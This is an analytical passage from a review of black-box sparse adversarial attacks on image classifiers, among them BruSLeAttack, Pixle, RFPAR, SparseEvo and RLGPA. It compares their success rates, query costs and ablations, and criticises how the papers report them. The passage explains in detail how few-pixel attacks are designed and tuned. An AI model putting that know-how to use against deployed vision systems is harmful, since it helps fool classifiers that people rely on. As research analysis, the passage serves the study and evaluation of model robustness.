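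The results on the smaller datasets are more precise because Vo and colleagues ran many more attacks on them. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a ResNet-18 with 9,000 pairs of image and target class and 500 queries each. With 10 pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 68.2% of pairs and Sparse-RS on 66.3%. With 40 pixels, the rates were 98.5% and 98.0%. Over ten repetitions with new random pictures, BruSLeAttack's success rate had a standard deviation of less than half a point. On STL-10, with about 60,000 pairs, 50 pixels and 4,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 94.1% and Sparse-RS on 91.6%. BruSLeAttack's advantage on these datasets is therefore small but probably real.

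The transformer was harder to fool than the ResNets with both attacks. Vo and colleagues suggest that this is because its attention covers the whole image, so a few altered pixels matter less. They tested only one transformer, so their results can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training. The ResNet-50 trained on altered textures was about as easy to fool as the ordinary one in untargeted attacks, although it resists many other kinds of image damage.

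Wang and colleagues ran BruSLeAttack independently in their GreedyPixel tests. Their results confirm that the method works, but they do not confirm the size of its lead over Sparse-RS.

### Which part of BruSLeAttack helps

BruSLeAttack differs from Sparse-RS in its fixed random picture, its learned weights, and its preference for large colour differences. Vo and colleagues tested the first by giving Sparse-RS a fixed random picture too. This shrinks the search space, but on its own it did not improve Sparse-RS's success rate in targeted attacks on ImageNet. With 500 pixels, the rate fell from 69.3% to 67.3% at 4,000 queries and from 94.3% to 93.8% at 10,000.

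A smaller search space seems to help an attack that keeps a record of its failures. When Vo and colleagues let BruSLeAttack choose between two random colours at each position, its success rate on CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels fell from 68.2% to 60.1%, and with four colours it fell to 57.9%. These attacks had only 500 queries, too few to learn much about several colours per position. Using extreme colours mattered even more, since drawing each colour value uniformly from the range 0 to 1 lowered the success rate to 55.5%.

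To test the preference for large colour differences, they removed the map $M$ and ran targeted attacks on 500 pairs of an ImageNet image and a target class. The model appears to be ResNet-50, since the rates for Sparse-RS nearly match those above.

| Pixels | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack without the map | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 38.4% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
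| 200 | 4,000 | 48.4% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 78.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| 300 | 4,000 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

With 100 or 200 pixels and 10,000 queries, the map accounts for the whole lead over Sparse-RS. The learned weights appear to matter more at 300 pixels, especially early in the attack. This is probably because a small mask has less room for pixels with poor colours, and the map at least rules out pixels that barely change the image.

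Even this table doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because BruSLeAttack without the map also has its own exchange schedule and a choice of ten starting masks. On CIFAR-10, replacing the schedule with two common alternatives reduced performance by less than 1.5 points, but neither alternative was the Sparse-RS schedule. The paper does not include a run of BruSLeAttack with all the weights held equal, which would show how much the learning contributes.

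Learning does not guarantee success either. Vo and colleagues also ran Casmopolitan, a general Bayesian optimiser that searches over positions and colours, on 900 CIFAR-10 pairs with 250 queries each. BruSLeAttack beat it at every pixel budget. Casmopolitan works on a shrunken image and enlarges the result, which makes individual pixels hard to control.

### Pixle and RFPAR: gains over weaker baselines

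Pixle picks a small block of pixels at random and copies each pixel's colour to a random position elsewhere in the image, so it adds no new colours. It makes up to 50 trials from the same starting image, keeps the one that lowers the true-class probability most, and repeats from the resulting image for up to 100 rounds. There is no set limit on the number of changed pixels, and a larger block changes more of them per round.

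Using blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, Ponponi and colleagues report a 98.0% success rate against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an average of 341 queries and 156 changed pixels. Copying one pixel at a time reduced the average to 29 changed pixels but raised the average number of queries to 1,417 and lowered the success rate to 94.5%.

Single-pixel Pixle thus roughly matched the success rate of Sparse-RS with 50 pixels, but used a few more queries. Pixle's average of 29 pixels is not directly comparable with Sparse-RS's limit of 50, because some images may have needed far more than 29. The two papers also used different images. Pixle's results suggest that extreme colours are not essential, since colours already in the photograph were usually enough to fool the model.

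For search design, the more useful result is Pomponi and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Pixle on a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. One version kept the best of about 50 trials, and the other accepted every trial that lowered the loss. The best-of-50 version fooled the model on every image, with an average of 209 queries and 11 changed pixels. The other version fooled it on only 94.3% of images, even with 10,000 trials, and changed 22 pixels on average. Pixle never deliberately restores an altered pixel, so a poor change tends to stay in the image. Sparse-RS also accepts any improvement, but it can drop a bad pixel later.

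RFPAR trains a neural network during the attack. The network receives the image and proposes positions and extreme colours for a few pixels, about two at a time for a 224 by 224 image. The reward is the fall in the true-class probability, plus 1 if the label changes. A memory stores the image with the highest reward so far. When the best reward stops improving, the attack resets the network, clears the memory and starts a new cycle from the image it had stored. The changes build up over the cycles until the target model misclassifies the image.

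Song and colleagues compared RFPAR with Pixle on six ImageNet networks. These are three of them:

| Network | Pixle: success | Pixle: colour values / queries | RFPAR: success | RFPAR: colour values / queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 51.4% | 286 / 728 | 64.1% | 211 / 613 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 89.1% | 538 / 663 | 95.3% | 138 / 442 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.3% | 243 / 625 | 91.7% | 152 / 464 |

The paper counts the nonzero elements of the perturbation, so its figures appear to be numbers of colour values rather than whole pixels. OnePixel's score of 15 is consistent with this, since five pixels have 15 colour values. If the figures do count colour values, RFPAR's 138 on ResNeXt-50 corresponds to at least 46 pixels.

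RFPAR succeeded more often than Pixle on all six networks while changing fewer values and making fewer queries, so the lack of a common budget hardly affects that comparison. The test is also an independent rerun of Pixle, whose success rates were between 51% and 89%, well below the 98% and 99% in its own paper. The two papers attacked different networks, so the drop does not necessarily mean the original results were wrong.

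The other baselines are weak. OnePixel changed only five pixels, and ScratchThat uses differential evolution to draw curves across the image. In a separate test by Vo and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with attacks limited to five pixels and 1,000 queries, OnePixel succeeded on 62.3% and BruSLeAttack on 86.4%. Beating OnePixel is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would fare against Sparse-RS.

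Neither the Pixle paper nor the RFPAR paper included Sparse-RS in these tests. For ViT-B, results from Vo and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their run of Sparse-RS reached 64.8% with 80 pixels and a limit of 1,000 queries, while RFPAR reached 64.1% with an average of at least 70 pixels and 613 queries. The transformers had different weights, which could hide a modest advantage for either attack, but there is no sign of a large advantage for RFPAR.

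Song and colleagues also tested RFPAR without its memory and without its resets. Memory greatly raised the success rate, while resetting the network helped only when the attack also had a memory. Much of RFPAR's strength may therefore come from keeping the best image so far, which Sparse-RS does without training a network. A fair test of whether training the network helps would replace it with random proposals and leave the rest of the attack unchanged.

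### SA-MOO and STROKE: gains under a different constraint

SA-MOO adds 1, −1 or 0 to each colour value of a selected pixel. Adding 1 or −1 pushes the value to an end of its valid range. Since every nonzero change has size 1, the Euclidean length of the total change, before clipping, is the square root of the number of nonzero changes. Reducing the length therefore also reduces that number.

The attack maintains a population of candidate images. It exchanges pixels between pairs of candidates, makes random replacements much as Sparse-RS does, and ranks the results by three rules:

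- An image that fools the model ranks above one that does not.
- If both fool the model, the one with the smaller total change ranks higher.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss ranks higher.

The attack therefore tries only to lower the loss until its first success. It then uses the remaining queries to remove unnecessary changes. The original Sparse-RS instead stops at its first success and leaves all $k$ pixels changed. Comparing their final pixel counts would mostly measure this difference, so Williams and Li modified Sparse-RS to follow the same rules and allow zero changes.

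The SA-MOO paper reports in its introduction that the attack had higher success rates and changed fewer pixels than both the modified Sparse-RS and three white-box attacks, though its abstract more cautiously calls the success rates "competitive". The exchange of pixels between candidates seems to add little. In untargeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, the success rates were 84.4% and 76.9% both with and without the exchange, and the attack changed about 15 of a permitted 24 pixels on average either way. Most of the reduction in pixels probably comes from continuing the search after the first success, which any random search could do. No other group appears to have repeated these tests.

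STROKE uses rectangles of a fixed size, typically 24 by 2 pixels, and chooses their position, angle and colour. The attack first adds rectangles one at a time, trying 25 candidates for each and keeping the best. It then removes one rectangle at a time and tries 25 replacements, accepting only those that improve on the old one. With rectangles of 18 by 2 pixels and about 1% of the image covered, the replacement phase raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%. However, the version without this phase stopped earlier and so used fewer queries.

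STROKE beat Patch-RS by 98.4% to 92.4%, as reported earlier, and used about half as many queries on average (796 against 1,557). IMPACT, an evolutionary search over irregular patches, reached 95.8% in the same rerun but took 22.5 seconds per image, against 0.22 for STROKE. All three results come from the same images and hardware. A wider comparison in the paper is less reliable because it takes its baseline figures from the IMPACT paper. In that comparison, STROKE did worse than IMPACT at targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 43.0% against 57.8% at 2% coverage and 10,000 queries.

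The area limits were not equal even in the rerun, because STROKE's limit applies to the average over a batch, including images it has already fooled. If STROKE fooled half the batch at 1% coverage, the remaining images could reach 3% before the average hit 2%. The extra area goes to the difficult images, where it helps most.

Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, tested transfer attacks rather than score-based ones, but found that applying a coverage limit to each image can change which attack ranks higher. GPG, which limits only its average coverage, had an average success rate of about 21% over ten models, compared with 12.8% for PGD0. When Song and Jung counted a success only if the image itself stayed within 10% coverage, GPG fell to 7.95%, behind PGD0.

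The shape of the rectangles is a less certain source of STROKE's gain. In a test on ResNet-50, rectangles of 18 by 2 pixels succeeded on 99.4% of images, circles of about the same area on 96.8%, and squares on 93.0%. The squares also needed twice as many queries as the circles. Squares and circles six or seven pixels wide are almost the same shape, so it is hard to see why their results should differ so much. On ViT-B/16, the three success rates were within one percentage point of each other.

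Gupta and colleagues did not compare STROKE with the version of Sparse-RS that changes separate pixels. A STROKE attack that covers 2% of an ImageNet image changes about 1,000 pixels, while Sparse-RS fooled ResNet-50 on every image in its inventors' test by changing 150 pixels. STROKE is useful to an attacker who can only add solid marks, but it is no improvement on random search for one who can change pixels anywhere.

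## Experiments with labels only: Pointwise, SparseEvo and learned restoration

Sparse-RS and its successors decide which changes to keep by comparing losses, which an attacker who sees only labels cannot compute. Near the original image, almost every query returns the same label, so the attacker cannot tell a good change from a bad one.

### Working backwards

Label-only attacks usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) did this in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* with the Boundary Attack, a dense method that takes random steps towards the original image and keeps those that leave the label wrong. A sparse attack takes a simpler step, which restores one or more changed pixels to their original colours and is undone if the model then returns the right label. The attacker has a working adversarial image throughout, so running out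 of queries only means that more pixels stay changed.

The 3 by 3 grey image from the Sparse-RS example can show how this goes. Its original margin is 0.30. Suppose random noise has changed six of the nine pixels:

| Changed pixel | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|
| Middle, black | −0.20 |
| Bottom right, white | −0.15 |
| Top middle, white | −0.09 |
| Top right, black | −0.05 |
| Centre left, white | −0.04 |
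| Bottom left, white | +0.08 |

The margin is now −0.15, so the model is wrong. The attacker sees neither the effects nor the margin, and tries the six restorations in some random order. Here are two possible orders, with the margin after each trial:

| Trial | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top middle: −0.06, accept | Bottom left: −0.23, accept |
| 2 | Bottom right: +0.09, undo | Middle: −0.03, accept |
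| 3 | Bottom left: −0.14, accept | Top middle: +0.06, undo |
| 4 | Middle: +0.06, undo | Bottom right: +0.12, undo |
| 5 | Centre left: −0.10, accept | Centre left: +0.01, undo |
| 6 | Top right: −0.05, accept | Top right: +0.02, undo |
| Pixels still changed | 2 | 4 |

Both searches end when no single pixel can go back to its original colour without changing the label. The first has found the best possible pair. The second restored its strongest pixel at trial 2, because the label held without it, and cannot change that pixel again. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for spam filters can continue from such a point because it may replace two changes with one new one, whereas the image attacks below only restore pixels.

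One label-only attack, *LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021), starts from the original image and blends in sparse details from a second image until the label changes. The second image must still have a different label from the original.

### Where the search starts

An untargeted attack can start from noise. The Boundary Attack gives every pixel a random colour and draws again if the model predicts the correct label. The sparse attacks do better with salt-and-pepper noise because it leaves many pixels unchanged and sets the others, scattered across the image, to the extreme values of black or white.

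A model is very unlikely to classify noise as one chosen class out of a thousand, so a targeted attack starts from a real image of that class. To make a model classify a minibus as a warplane, the attacker starts with a photograph of a warplane and replaces its pixels with minibus pixels as long as the model still classifies the image as a warplane. At first, nearly all 50,176 pixels differ from the minibus photograph. Their colours come from the warplane photograph, so most are not corner values.

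The search needs only a yes-or-no test, which can cover more than one label. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) applies the search to models that label every pixel, and counts an attack as successful as long as a set share of those labels has changed.

### Pointwise: one value at a time

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced the Pointwise attack in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The attack adds salt-and-pepper noise until the model misclassifies the image. It then goes through the changed pixels repeatedly, restoring each one if the label stays wrong, until it can restore no more. They ran it ten times per image because the result depends on the noise and the order in which it tries the pixels.

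Most of Pointwise's sparsity comes from restoring pixels. On an ordinary MNIST network, salt-and-pepper noise alone had to change a median of 44 pixels to cause an error, and Pointwise reduced this to 9. On a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, the median fell from 161 to 10.

On colour images, Pointwise works on single colour values instead of whole pixels. Foolbox's documentation page *Decision-based attacks* describes a separate binary search for each colour value, between its starting value and its original one. A re-implementation, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019), first tries to restore values one per query, in an order that it reshuffles after every success. It then uses binary search on the rest, with up to ten queries per value. The binary search can make a change smaller, but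 a smaller change still counts in the L0 distance.

Restoring one value per query is far too slow for a targeted attack on a large photograph. In the tests reported in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, Pointwise had a median sparsity of 0.9997 after 10,000 queries on ImageNet and 0.9975 after 20,000. It looks as if the attack did nothing, but these figures count whole pixels, and a pixel stays changed until the attack has restored all three of its colour values. If each of 20,000 queries restored one of the 150,528 values at random, the share of fully restored pixels would be

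$$\left(\frac{20{,}000}{150{,}528}\right)^3 \approx 0.0023,$$

which leaves a sparsity of 0.9977. The same sum for 10,000 queries gives 0.9997. The measured figures match, so Pointwise was probably succeeding with nearly every query and still getting nowhere.

### SparseEvo, step by step

SparseEvo, the attack that Vo and colleagues (2022) proposed in the same paper, restores several whole pixels per query. It describes a candidate by a mask $v$ with one bit per pixel, and builds the image from the original $x$ and the starting image $s$:

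$$\tilde{x} = (1-v)\odot x + v\odot s.$$

As with BruSLeAttack's mask, a 1 marks a changed pixel. Its colour always comes from the starting image. The search maintains a population of ten masks:

1. **Starting population.** Set every bit to 1 where the two images differ. Make each of the ten masks by switching off a random 0.4% of the image's pixels, which is 4 on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet. If the model no longer gives the wrong label, draw again.
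2. **Recombination.** Pick two masks at random, leaving out the best one. Mix them by tossing a coin for each bit. Then keep a pixel switched on only if it is on in both the best mask and the mixture.
3. **Mutation.** Switch off a further random share $\mu$ of the pixels that are still on.
4. **Fitness.** Submit the resulting image. If the label is right again (or, in a targeted attack, is anything but the target), the fitness is infinite. Otherwise it is the Euclidean distance to the original, and lower is better.
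5. **Selection.** If the new mask is fitter than the worst of the ten, it replaces that one. Return to step 2.

For example, suppose the best of three six-pixel masks is 110111 and the other two are 101111 and 111101. The coin tosses may mix the other two into 101101. Combining this with the best mask gives 100101, so a single query tests the restorations from all three masks together.

In the algorithm as printed, recombination soon stops having any effect. A new mask is always a subset of the best one, so it becomes the new best as soon as the attack accepts it. After nine acceptances, the population consists of the original best mask and its descendants, each nested inside the one before. Every mask then contains all the pixels of the current best mask, and so does any mixture of two masks, so step 2 removes nothing. Before that point, recombination can remove at most the pixels restored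 in the nine other masks, 36 on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 on ImageNet, and mutation has to remove the rest.

The SparseEvo paper tests recombination by comparing two ways of choosing the masks, but it includes no run without recombination. By this reading, SparseEvo is mostly a Pointwise attack that restores random groups of whole pixels and shrinks the groups as fewer changed pixels remain. The Euclidean distance also hardly matters, since an image that keeps only some of the changes is closer to the original by any measure.

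### What SparseEvo achieved

Vo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. In the targeted tests they tried all nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and five random ones per image on ImageNet. Each cell gives the median sparsity, counted in pixels, and the success rate:

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 0.0078 / 88.0% | 0.0049 / 96.5% |
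| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.0078 / 96.2% | 0.0049 / 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 0.9612 / 0% | 0.0311 / 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 0.7863 / 0% | 0.0251 / 99.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.0016 / 68.0% | 0.0008 / 96.5% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.0012 / 77.0% | 0.0008 / 99.0% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 0.9997 / 0% | 0.0511 / 48.5% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 0.9975 / 0% | 0.0076 / 99.1% |

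An attack counts as successful here if its sparsity falls below a set limit. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, that limit was probably 0.05, or about 2,500 pixels, because the median sparsity was 0.0511 and just under half of the attacks succeeded.

SparseEvo's untargeted medians are 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and about 40 on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 60 for Pointwise. The difference is much larger in targeted attacks, for the reason given above. Attacking without scores still takes many more queries or changed pixels. SparseEvo's median targeted attack on ImageNet changed about 2,560 pixels after 10,000 queries and about 380 after 20,000. BruSLeAttack, which uses scores, succeeded on 82.7% of its targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 200 pixels and 10,000 queries.

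The paper also compares the ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, on 100 images. This table gives the share of attacks that failed to get within the sparsity limit:

| Goal and limit | Queries | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 0.004 | 2,000 | 5% | 25% |
| Untargeted, 0.004 | 5,000 | 0% | 7% |
| Targeted, 0.02 | 10,000 | 66.8% | 20% |
| Targeted, 0.02 | 20,000 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The transformer resisted untargeted attacks better than the ResNet-50, as it did against BruSLeAttack. Under targeted attacks, it looks much weaker than the ResNet-50 at 10,000 queries and no different at 20,000. The gap at 10,000 probably reflects how fast the search could restore pixels on each model, since the search on the ResNet-50 was still far from finished.

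More queries do not always help, because a search that only restores pixels can run out of moves, as the second order did in the worked example. In a separate test on 100 CIFAR-10 image pairs, SparseEvo's mean sparsity in targeted attacks reached 0.025, about 26 pixels, after 2,000 queries and was still 0.025 after 20,000.

That test also shows that a dense label-only attack is hard to make sparse. Vo and colleagues took HopSkipJump, which estimates a gradient from labels near the decision boundary, and reduced each result to the fewest changed pixels that kept the target label. After 20,000 queries, its mean sparsity was 0.94. Each reduction took several queries, and the next dense step changed the whole image again.

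### How many pixels to restore at once

To see whether group size alone explained Pointwise's slowness, Vo and colleagues let it restore several colour values per query. They ran targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. A selection of the mean sparsities:

| Values restored per query | 1,000 queries | 4,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original Pointwise) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
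| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| SparseEvo | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Large groups are best early on and small ones later, and no fixed size comes close to SparseEvo. A simple model explains why. Suppose $L$ positions are still changed, and the wrong label depends on $n$ of them. A random group of $g$ positions can go back safely only if it contains none of the $n$, so the expected number restored per query is about

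$$g\left(1-\frac{n}{L}\right)^g.$$

This is highest when $g$ is close to $L/n$, where about 37% of queries succeed. If 500 of the changed values are needed, the best group has about 200 values when 100,000 are still changed and about 10 when 5,000 are. The group size should therefore shrink in proportion to $L$, as it does in SparseEvo. This calculation is only approximate for real networks, because changed pixels can substitute for one another and the set of needed ones is not fixed.

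### RLGPA: planning the restoration

Zhou and colleagues use the same principle in RLGPA and add a learned planner that chooses how to restore. The attack works on colour values. In each round the planner picks one of seven actions, which combine a group size with a rule for forming and ordering the groups. The medium group size is 0.2% of the values still changed, rounded up. The planner can also choose groups twice or half as large. There are three rules:

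- **Primary** sorts the values by how much they differ from the original and tries the smallest changes first.
- **Safe** forms random groups and tries those with the largest average change first.
- **Memory** gives each value the score $(a+1)/(a+r+2)$, where $a$ and $r$ count the accepted and rejected restorations that included it, and tries the groups with the highest average score first.

In effect, the Memory rule tries whichever value has failed the fewest times. An accepted restoration returns a value to normal and removes it from the search permanently, so every remaining value has $a = 0$. Its score is 1/2 if the attack has never tried it, 1/3 after one failure and 1/5 after three.

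The attack tests up to 32 groups with one query each, keeps the restorations that leave the label wrong, and forms new groups from the values still changed. The planner is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning during the attack. Its inputs are 56 numbers that describe the attack's progress, such as the share of values still changed, the remaining budget and the success of recent actions. None of them describes the image. Its reward depends mainly on what share of the values it tried to restore stayed restored, and this share counts for more late in the attack. Its training carries over from one image to the next.

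Zhou and colleagues varied the medium group size in targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. The model above predicts their results surprisingly well. RLGPA typically ended these attacks with about 500 values changed, so the predictions below use $n = 500$:

| Group size, as a share of the values left | Predicted chance of success | Predicted share restored per query | Measured queries to reach sparsity 0.005 |
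|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.061% | 14,500 |
| 0.2% | 37% | 0.074% | 11,500 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.041% | 15,500 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.007% | not reached in 20,000 |

The predicted order is right in all four cases, even though the planner could double or halve the group size. On CIFAR-10, where only about 25 values remained at the end of a targeted attack, the model predicts that much larger groups, of about 4%, work best. There the 1% setting did slightly, but not significantly, better than the 0.2% setting.

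### RLGPA against Pointwise and SparseEvo

The main test gave all three attacks the same models and the same label-only access, on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images per goal. The models in this table are a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Each cell gives the median sparsity and the share of attacks that got within a sparsity of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 or 0.01 on ImageNet:

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
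|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 200 | 0.0059 / 91% | 0.0215 / 85% | 0.0033 / 93% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.0059 / 96% | 0.0215 / 86% | 0.0026 / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 0.4224 / 0% | 0.0210 / 90% | 0.0869 / 24% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 0.2236 / 11% | 0.0181 / 95% | 0.0085 / 99% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 2,000 | 0.0024 / 68% | 0.0026 / 87% | 0.0004 / 96% |
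| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.0016 / 80% | 0.0023 / 87.5% | 0.0004 / 99.5% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 0.7464 / 0% | 0.0275 / 20% | 0.0116 / 45.5% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 0.6564 / 0% | 0.0070 / 71.5% | 0.0034 / 88.5% |

RLGPA has the best result in every row except one. Results on ViT-B/16 are similar. With 20,000 queries and a stricter limit of 0.005, RLGPA succeeded on 73.0% of targeted attacks, compared with 15.5% for SparseEvo. SparseEvo did better in one of the untargeted comparisons on ViT-B/16, with 74.0% against RLGPA's 51.5% after 2,000 queries at the same limit.

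These sparsities are shares of colour values, which favours RLGPA because it restores values separately, while SparseEvo restores whole pixels. On CIFAR-10, RLGPA's 0.0026 is 8 values, which lie in at most 8 pixels, and SparseEvo's 0.0215 is 66 values, which need at least 22 pixels, so RLGPA changes fewer values and fewer pixels. In the targeted attack on ImageNet, RLGPA's 0.0034 is about 510 values, which could lie in anything from 170 to 510 pixels, and SparseEvo's 0.0070 is about 350 whole pixels. An attacker with a limit on changed pixels might therefore do no better with RLGPA.

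SparseEvo wins only once in the table, by 90% to 24%, in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the planner, which improves over the series of images and so helps more at larger budgets. The group sizes may be a more basic cause. Even if every query succeeds, getting from 3,072 changed values down to 5% of them takes more than 1,000 queries with the medium groups and nearly 600 with the largest, but roughly 300 with SparseEvo, which removes 1% of the remaining pixels at a time in this setting.

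### What the planner contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested the planner with unusual care. They reran targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with the same starting images and 2,000 queries, and changed only how the attack chose its actions:

| Choice of action | Median values still changed | Success at sparsity 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, carried over between images | 24.5 | 59% |
| Always Memory with medium groups | 25.5 | 57% |
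| Hand-written schedule | 30.5 | 50% |
| Learned planner, reset for each image | 122.5 | 21% |

The planner did not significantly beat the single fixed rule ($p = 0.85$). The fixed rule had a slightly lower mean, 33.7 values against the planner's 35.6, though 100 images may be too few to detect a small advantage for the planner.

Training did improve the planner. Zhou and colleagues froze it at various stages and tested it on 20 other images. The untrained planner left a median of 165 values changed. After training on 40 images it left 23, and the result improved on all 20 test images. It did much worse when they removed the progress figures from its input. An untrained network has an arbitrary preference among the seven actions, and one of five such networks happened to reach a median of 29. Much of the training may therefore go into learning that Memory works well, which an attacker can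 now assume.

The planner's reliance on earlier images matters most to someone with only one image to attack. When the planner was reset for each image, it succeeded on 21% of attacks, no better than the 25% that SparseEvo achieved at the same limit in the main test. The fixed Memory rule does not have to be trained on earlier images.

Two simpler parts of the design clearly helped. The median rose from 24.5 to 128 when the attack kept its first division into groups for the whole run, to 173 when it used only Primary, and to 301 when it used only Safe. Neither rule keeps a record of failures. Primary, for example, tries the smallest changes first, and if the label depends on all of those, it tries much the same ones again in the next round. Late in the attack, Memory with medium groups restored 0.46 values per query, compared with 0.04 for Primary and 0.10 for Safe.

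All these ablations use targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet attack starts with 49 times as many values, so a planner that switches from coarse to fine restoration could help more there.

### Why Pointwise beat SparseEvo in the newer test

In the untargeted rows of RLGPA's test, Pointwise has a lower median sparsity than SparseEvo, which reverses the result in SparseEvo's own paper. The table sets the medians from the two papers side by side, with the SparseEvo paper first in each pair:

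| Test | Pointwise | SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, 500 queries | 0.0078 / 0.0059 | 0.0049 / 0.0215 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 5,000 queries | 0.0012 / 0.0016 | 0.0008 / 0.0023 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 2,000 queries | 0.7863 / 0.2236 | 0.0251 / 0.0181 |
| ImageNet, targeted, 20,000 queries | 0.9975 / 0.6564 | 0.0076 / 0.0070 |

Some of the reversal comes from counting colour values, which gives Pointwise credit for pixels it has partly restored. This could explain the whole reversal on ImageNet, because the roughly 240 values Pointwise changed may lie in more than the 115 pixels SparseEvo changed. It can't explain all of it on CIFAR-10, where Pointwise changed 18 values, and so at most 18 pixels, while SparseEvo changed at least 22.

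The two papers also seem to have used different versions of Pointwise. In the newer ImageNet test, Pointwise's median sparsity fell by 0.09, or about 13,500 values, between 10,000 and 20,000 queries. An attack that restores one value per query could have restored at most 10,000 values over those queries.

SparseEvo's untargeted results changed more, from 5 pixels to 22 on CIFAR-10 and from 40 to about 115 on ImageNet. Its targeted results stayed about the same or improved, so the newer implementation probably works. Untargeted attacks differ mainly by starting from noise, and Vo and colleagues had found that the kind of noise matters. Zhou and colleagues say they used identical starting images in their ablations, but do not say so for the comparison between attacks. A poor starting image would hurt SparseEvo badly, because it cannot add pixels or recolour them.

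However, the transformer results do not fit this explanation. With 5,000 queries, SparseEvo's untargeted success rate on ViT-B/16 was 93% in both papers, at nearly the same sparsity limit. The problem affected only the two ResNets, and neither paper gives enough detail to identify its cause.

Even within the newer test, the ranking of the two attacks depends on the measure. On ImageNet, Pointwise had the lower median sparsity after 5,000 queries, but SparseEvo reached a sparsity of 0.01 or less on 87.5% of images, against 80% for Pointwise.

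The discrepancy also affects RLGPA's untargeted lead. The 8 colour values it changes on CIFAR-10 lie in 3 to 8 pixels, and the roughly 60 it changes on ImageNet lie in 20 to 60. The medians in SparseEvo's own paper, 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet, fall within these ranges.

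## What reported query counts can and cannot show

In the same run on VGG with 50 changed pixels, Sparse-RS used a mean of 737 queries and a median of 88. A query statistic depends on the attack, but also on how the experimenters treated failures, what they counted as a query and how long they planned to search.

### Failed attacks

Suppose attack A succeeds on 90% of images with a mean of 500 queries per success, and attack B succeeds on 60% with a mean of 200. If only successes count, B looks two and a half times as efficient. But with a budget of 10,000, every failure also used 10,000 queries. The means over all images are

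$$A: \; 0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}450, \qquad B: \; 0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}120.$$

B's average over successes is low partly because B fails on the hard images, which then drop out of the calculation.

Averaging queries over successful attacks alone would have changed a ranking in the Sparse-RS paper. With 150 pixels on ResNet-50, PGD0 with estimated gradients succeeded on 59.4% of images, and Croce and colleagues report a mean of 4,263 queries with failures included. Failures account for 4,060 of that mean, and the remaining 203 works out to about 342 queries per successful attack. Sparse-RS succeeded on every image and averaged 359 queries, so PGD0 would have ranked slightly ahead.

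Counting each failure as the full budget makes the mean depend on the budget. If A's budget were 20,000 and the extra queries brought no new successes, its mean would rise from 1,450 to 2,450. The rule also doesn't fit attacks that give up early, because their failures use less than the full budget. In targeted patch attacks on VGG with a limit of 50,000 queries, a reinforcement-learning attack called TPA succeeded on 5.1% of images with a mean of 29,934 queries, while a gradient-estimating attack succeeded on 23.9% with a mean of 44,134. TPA's mean is lower only because it can stop before its budget runs out. If each of its failures had been counted as 50,000 queries, its mean would have been at least 47,450.

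### Mean or median

The mean is the right figure for estimating the total number of queries. Attacking 1,000 images with Sparse-RS in the VGG test would take about 737,000 queries, while multiplying the median by 1,000 would give only 88,000. The median describes a typical image and doesn't reflect how many queries the hardest images take. Even without the failures, the Sparse-RS mean was about 509, nearly six times the median.

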